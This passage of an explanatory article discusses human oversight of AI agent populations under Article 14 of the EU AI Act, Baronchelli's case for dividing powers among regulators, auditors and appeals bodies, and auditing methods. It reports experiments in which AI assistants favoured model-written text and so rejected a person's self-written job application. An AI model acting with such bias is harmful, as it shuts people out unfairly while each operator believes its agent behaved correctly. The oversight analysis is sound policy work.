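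Baum and colleagues say this is arguably in line with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The article requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, while the systems are in use. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it. An agenda written in advance wouldn't meet those requirements alone, but it might if combined with live alerts, a stop button and someone competent to respond. Baum and colleagues intend the agenda to complement direct intervention.

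A coarse lever is further from the oversight that Article 14 describes. An operator who sets a fee for a whole market doesn't oversee any particular agent and usually can't see why it acted. The fee also doesn't relieve an employer of responsibility for an agent that rejects its job applicants. But the operator can apply the same cycle to a population by setting conditions, observing the results and revising the conditions. This satisfies much of the test for human direction, whereas setting conditions once and never inspecting the results would not.

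Someone also needs the right to set the direction. The research leader may write her agent's agenda because it acts for her, but no one person has that right over the thousands of agents that act for other people.

### Dividing powers and hearing appeals

Baronchelli describes this gap using Thomas Hobbes's word "author", which in *Leviathan* means the person bound by what a representative agrees to. The standard terms that emerge from agents' deals have no author in this sense.

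Hobbes's remedy for disorder was a single sovereign. Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers dividing powers among institutions, as markets do. In a stock market, an exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate, and a court can award compensation. After the flash crash of 2010, US exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. For agents, one body might set fees and limits, another might conduct audits, and a third might hear complaints.

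Dividing control of a lever among several bodies helps prevent abuse, but it also makes the lever harder to use, as the mackerel negotiations illustrate. A rule that lets one body impose a brief emergency limit alone, but requires others to approve any extension, would help. It is unclear who would get that power over AI agents that trade across borders.

Baronchelli's test is whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach a person with the authority to correct it. Suppose employers' agents keep rejecting a job applicant's letter, which she wrote herself. Baronchelli cites experiments by Walter Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants tended to prefer descriptions written by language models to those written by people. Each employer could truthfully say that its agent had followed instructions, so complaining to them one at a time might not help her.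 An appeals body that saw hundreds of similar cases could order a change in how all the agents read applications.

Complaints would also alert an authority to problems that don't show up in its totals, such as the same 100 agents being shut out of a market every hour. But people complain only about harm they notice, and the sellers with weaker agents in Project Deal thought their bargains were fair. An auditor could look for such harm by having different agents sell identical goods and comparing the prices.
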